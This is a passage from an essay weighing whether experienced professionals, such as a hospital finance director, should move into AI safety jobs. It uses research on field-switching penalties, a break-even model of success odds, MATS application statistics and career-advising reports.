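Rowlands and Todd both thought that experienced people who can move into direct work on a problem would usually do more good that way than by donating. The finance director has reason to doubt that this applies to her, because she knows roughly what her present work achieves and would be giving it up for a job she may not get.

### Reasons to stay

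Experienced people may lose some expertise and standing when they change fields. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found that the further scientists move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tends to have. This held across fields and career stages, and during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many scientists had good reason to change subject. Lost standing can't be the whole explanation, because *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty for changing discipline even in PhD admissions, where applicants have little reputation to lose. Those who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional impact. However, having a referee who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty.

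Staying can also be a disadvantage if the field is changing. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) looked at machine-learning researchers after deep learning took over around 2013. Those who stuck to their earlier directions published more but had less influence. All three studies are about researchers, so they provide little evidence about managers. A finance director's skills may transfer better than a chemist's, because budgets and audits work much the same way everywhere.

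The next-best candidate may also be nearly as good. One hiring manager interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* routinely saw at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready to advance. If the finance director is the best of 20 strong candidates, the institute may lose little by hiring the second best.

Finally, she can help without leaving. A commenter on gergo's *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* (2025) described matching lobbyists with 20 to 40 years' experience to organisations that needed policy help. The lobbyists contribute their contacts to a short project and then return to their usual clients. She could also donate or use the other routes Todd suggested for people who stay put.

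### Snodin's case for switching

In *Mid-career people* (2022), Ben Snodin urged experienced professionals to consider jobs at organisations inspired by effective altruism, especially those trying to protect the long-term future. He had a PhD and had worked in finance for five years when he joined a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in March 2020. By "mid-career" he meant roughly ages 27 to 50, so some of his readers had much less experience than the finance director.

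He argued that AI safety, biosecurity and related fields had a great deal of valuable work to do and too few people doing it. Experienced people could start quickly, which mattered because managers had little time to train anyone. He thought that salaries were often between $60,000 and $150,000 and that the work was enjoyable.

Snodin also listed beliefs that had held him back:

- He thought people in the field were too busy to talk to him, but many were glad to talk to anyone serious about joining.
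- He thought his CV was irrelevant to the institute, which then offered him a place.
- He feared that the field would be full by the time he had spent two years learning a skill. Looking back, he thought that if he had started on technical AI safety in 2015, he would have had years of useful experience by 2022.
- He thought he needed an original idea. In fact there were plenty of ideas, and the shortage was of people with time to develop them.
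- He gave himself a 50% chance of disliking the work and going back to finance. He later decided that there were so many kinds of work that he was unlikely to be unsuited to all of them.

This is useful encouragement for people who underrate themselves, but Snodin got in. Someone who held the same beliefs and failed might say those beliefs were accurate. He admitted that newcomers might lose job security and income, might not know what to aim for, and would probably get many rejections. He didn't expect everyone to find a job, and he thought people already having a great impact elsewhere should perhaps stay.

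One reader thought the post sounded too good to be true, because if these jobs were so attractive, plenty of people with the right skills would already be competing for them. Others replied that few people share the views that make this work seem worthwhile, and that the research is often confusing and brings little outside prestige. Snodin agreed that the views were unusual, but said there weren't many great jobs to slot into and that those often had too many applicants.

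Another reader asked how to explain such a job to a bank if the Future Fund, then a large new funder, ran out of money. It did that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Snodin's advice about the work may have held up better than his optimism about funding.

A third reader already had a fairly effective job and worried less about a lack of savings than about giving up certain impact for uncertain impact. They couldn't tell how much of their reluctance was just loss aversion. Snodin replied that someone who only wants to maximise impact should probably accept some uncertainty, depending on how easily they could return after a year.

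### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows where Snodin and someone who prefers to stay disagree. Suppose a person has *T* working years left and would lose *t* of them to the move. Let *s* be the good they do each year by staying, and *v* the good they would do each year in the new role. Assume that someone who fails goes back to doing *s*.

If the chance of success is *p*, staying produces *sT* in total, while trying to switch produces (*T* − *t*)(*pv* + (1 − *p*)*s*) on average. Trying is therefore better if

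*p* > *ts* / ((*T* − *t*)(*v* − *s*)).

The table uses invented numbers. The move takes one year (*t* = 1), and staying does one unit of good a year (*s* = 1).

| Good done each year in the new role | Chance of success needed with 15 years left | Chance needed with 3 years left |
|---|---|---|
| *v* = 3 | about 4% | 25% |
| *v* = 1.2 | about 36% | out of reach |

A switch is worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed when someone has fifteen years left to work and the new job would be three times as good. But if they have three years left and the new job is only 20% better, staying is better even if the switch is certain to succeed, because two years in the new job at 1.2 a year add up to 2.4, compared with 3 for staying.

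Snodin and his critics therefore disagree mainly about *v*. One commenter on his post thought direct work might do ten or a hundred times as much good as earning to give. At *v* = 10, someone with fifteen years left needs less than a 1% chance of getting the new job to justify trying, so a crowded job market is hardly a reason not to. Someone who thinks the new job is only slightly better needs a good chance of getting it.

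A switch is harder to justify for people with a short horizon, such as those close to retirement or those who take Todd's fast scenario seriously and think only the next few years will matter. If they switch at all, they have reason to do so quickly, because a year of retraining would use up a third of a three-year horizon.

The formula leaves out strain on the person and their family, as well as lost income, except where it reduces donations that the person has counted in *s*. It also treats *v* as a fixed benefit, although people can do harm in a role, for example by giving a government bad advice. If the new job has a 90% chance of doing 3 units of good a year and a 10% chance of doing 5 units of harm, its average benefit is 2.2 units a year, and the chance of success needed with fifteen years left rises from about 4% to 6%.

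### The chance of getting in

The most detailed recent figures come from MATS, the research fellowship where Cameron found work as a manager. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026, a rate of 5.7%. On the policy and strategy track, which might suit a former civil servant, 445 people applied (applicants could choose several tracks) and 17 got offers, just under 4%. Competition has increased, with applications rising from 878 to 2,210 in four cohorts, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* MATS's *Summer 2025* records 98 fellows that summer, and the programme had about 120 places a year later.

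MATS also marked down applicants from other fields on its empirical track. Research skills made up half of each applicant's score, and MATS multiplied that half by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the projects they had chosen. An applicant with this penalty and otherwise perfect marks would score 0.8 out of 1.

The 5.7% isn't comparable with the 4% in the table. MATS gives no breakdown by age or years of experience, a place on a research fellowship isn't a job, and one application doesn't take a year. The formula requires the chance that the whole attempt succeeds, over many applications. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied before, so the rate for a single round may understate a persistent applicant's chances.

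The Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, is closer to the finance director's case. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob reports that the first cohort drew more than 700 applications and that the organisers rejected most of them. He doesn't give the number accepted, but he says the organisers decided to interview nearly everyone who could explain the field's priorities clearly, and that most weak applications failed to do this. An outsider can get better at explaining those priorities by reading, so the average acceptance rate is a poor guide for someone who prepares well.

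Jobs can be just as competitive. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. In a hiring round with 85 applicants at the Centre for Effective Altruism, very experienced candidates often failed and traditional qualifications were almost unrelated to getting an offer, according to *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's full-stack engineer*. That was one small round for a programming job, so the findings may not hold for finance or operations.

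These figures cover only advertised openings. gergo guessed that organisations fill 30–50% of paid roles in the movement without an open hiring round. Barnes of 80,000 Hours replied that he would put the share above 80% for senior roles and around 20% for junior ones. If he is right, the application numbers understate the odds for a senior person with good contacts and overstate them for someone without contacts.

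Older applicants may also face prejudice. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on gergo's post, said he had often met young people in effective altruism who assumed that older colleagues were closed-minded or hard to work with. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, said this didn't match his experience. He had to learn how people in the field communicate, but found them receptive to his ideas when he was open to theirs.

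### What advisers have seen

Successif has advised many people in the finance director's position, and its *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* draws on over 400 sessions with more than 200 mid-career and senior professionals. Its main lessons are that rejection is normal, that contacts help more than mass applications, and that people sometimes keep studying because it feels safer than applying. One client talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable job through a referral. Another volunteered for four organisations, giving one an hour a week for three months and another a single two-hour workshop, and an AI safety group eventually invited them to join its advisory board.

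Some of Successif's clients got offers for jobs quite unlike their old ones. A school principal received an offer to manage research at an AI governance think tank, and a digital designer became a project director at an alignment organisation. These examples show that such moves are possible, but not how likely they are, because Successif gives no placement rate.

In 2023, Successif listed common fears among its clients, including lower pay, moving house and losing autonomy in a more junior role, based on 102 people it had advised. One reader warned that coaching can make people feel much helped without measurably changing what they do, and said this had been a constant problem with management training in workplaces they knew.

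Animal Advocacy Careers held 100 advising calls in 2024 and knew of eight career changes that followed. These numbers don't give a success rate, because one person can have several calls and some clients may not have been trying to change jobs. Other changes may have come later or gone unreported. The count covers people at every career stage, and it concerns animal advocacy rather than AI safety. Animal Advocacy Careers thought it had played a notable part in the eight moves, but some of those people might have moved anyway.

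### How much better the new job might be

The shortage of managers is the best reason to think *v* is high. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) draws on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written response from senior staff at AI safety organisations. Several of these staff reported a shortage of senior people who understood how businesses, governments or professions work outside AI safety. One organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough in weeks to be very useful. In another, people without an operations background were running operations, and colleagues had to correct their work.

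But one small, established research organisation said that finding such people wasn't among its main problems, because it had just filled its latest gap through a referral. Participants also disagreed about whether research managers needed a research background. One thought they did, while another thought seniority mattered more and that managers could learn the rest in weeks. There were few participants, mostly from governance and fieldbuilding groups, so their answers are evidence of a shortage in some places but don't establish how many experienced people the whole field could employ.

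Her *v* is counterfactual, so it also depends on how much good the runner-up would have done in the post. Suppose an operations post produces 10 units of good a year with the finance director in it. If the runner-up would have produced 9, she adds only 1, which is no more than the table shows her adding by staying in her current job. She adds 3 if the runner-up would have produced 7, and all 10 if the post would have stayed empty. Any good the runner-up goes on to do elsewhere is added to these figures.

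Interviewees for *New talent is coming to AI safety* described jobs that attracted hundreds of applicants but stayed unfilled for months. Employers may be too cautious, or many of the applicants may be weaker than they look. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled. A long vacancy is therefore stronger evidence that a candidate would have high counterfactual impact if they have passed a work test than if they have only read the advertisement.

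The finance director should treat her present job the same way. If the hospital can easily replace her, her *s* is smaller than the value of the work she does there. People who argue for staying sometimes discount the new job because someone else would do it, but forget that the same is true of the old one.

### The cost of trying

A year is a plausible guess for *t*, but the figure varies a lot. One senior professional in *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Many of the 18 experienced people interviewed had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences, often alongside full-time jobs. Seven no longer felt able to keep investing in the move. Most interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article on hiring problems, so people with bad experiences may be overrepresented. Marais (2026),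 a freelance web developer who had made the move a priority since late 2025, describes similar difficulties in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*.

People who keep their jobs while they search lose far less. If the search loses them only a tenth of the good they do in a year, someone with three years left needs about a 2% chance of getting a job three times as good to make the search worthwhile, rather than 25%. Searching for a job only 20% better also becomes worthwhile if the chance of getting it is at least about 17%. Snodin suggested starting with part-time work or consulting, and a commenter recommended asking for a sabbatical. These steps also help people find out whether they like the work.

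Grants can replace some of the lost income. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* are open even to people who could manage the move without help, provided they can explain what the money would change. BlueDot also offers smaller grants of up to $20,000, which can cover living costs. These grants don't make up for the good the person would have done in the old job.

Assuming that a failed switcher returns to *s* is optimistic for some professions. A surgeon's skills fade, and an employer may have filled the old post. If the person returns to a job worth 0.8 instead of 1, the chance of success needed to justify switching with fifteen years left rises from about 4% to 12% for a job three times as good, and from 36% to 68% for one that is 20% better. Some people also end up in neither job. Five of the 18 interviewees had started their own projects, which might turn out better or worse than either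 job.

### The 2026 argument about fellowships

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) argues that AI safety loses experienced people because its main entry route suits beginners. A three-month fellowship may be a good deal for a graduate, but an established professional has to leave a job and take a large pay cut, with no promise of work afterwards. *On-ramps for mid-career, non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety*, by someone who had spent fifteen years as an editor in Russian-language media, similarly complains that the programmes, though open to the writer, seemed designed for someone younger and more academic.

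The proposed remedy has three steps. First, organisers identify people with strong track records and invite them to a short workshop modelled on Praxis, whose organisers used competition results to find the best debaters of the past decade, sent them some reading and gave them two days of talks and discussions. Second, those who want to switch get transition grants. Third, organisers match them with advisers or co-founders, or help them find senior jobs. The proposal assumes that experienced people could learn enough about AI safety from about a week of reading and a weekend workshop.

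Job advertisements, like workshops, can reach such people. In a comment on Roman's *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a mid-career grantmaker said that a job advertisement on LinkedIn had made them take AI safety seriously after years of vague interest.

One critic of the proposal doubted that people could learn enough so quickly, except perhaps for operations jobs. The critic also thought a difficult route might be useful because it selects committed people, and doubted that organisers could judge commitment before a workshop. But the critic accepted that family responsibilities can stop even committed people. The proposer replied that changing career is a big decision even with an invitation, so people who don't care about the problem are unlikely to go through with it. The proposer conceded that the plan wouldn't help people who need remote work or higher pay.

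The critic has a point about senior roles, where a person who doesn't share an organisation's aims can do real damage. But a hard route also favours people with savings and free time. Jacob says that the Lateral Workshop looks for signs of commitment that take some sacrifice, such as running a Saturday reading group or taking time off work to study. A single person with a year's savings can do these things much more easily than a parent with a mortgage who cares just as much. A paid work trial would test ability more directly, and a long conversation about the problem might reveal commitment while asking less of the applicant. Neither side offered figures on whether people who struggled to get in do better work than those who were invited.
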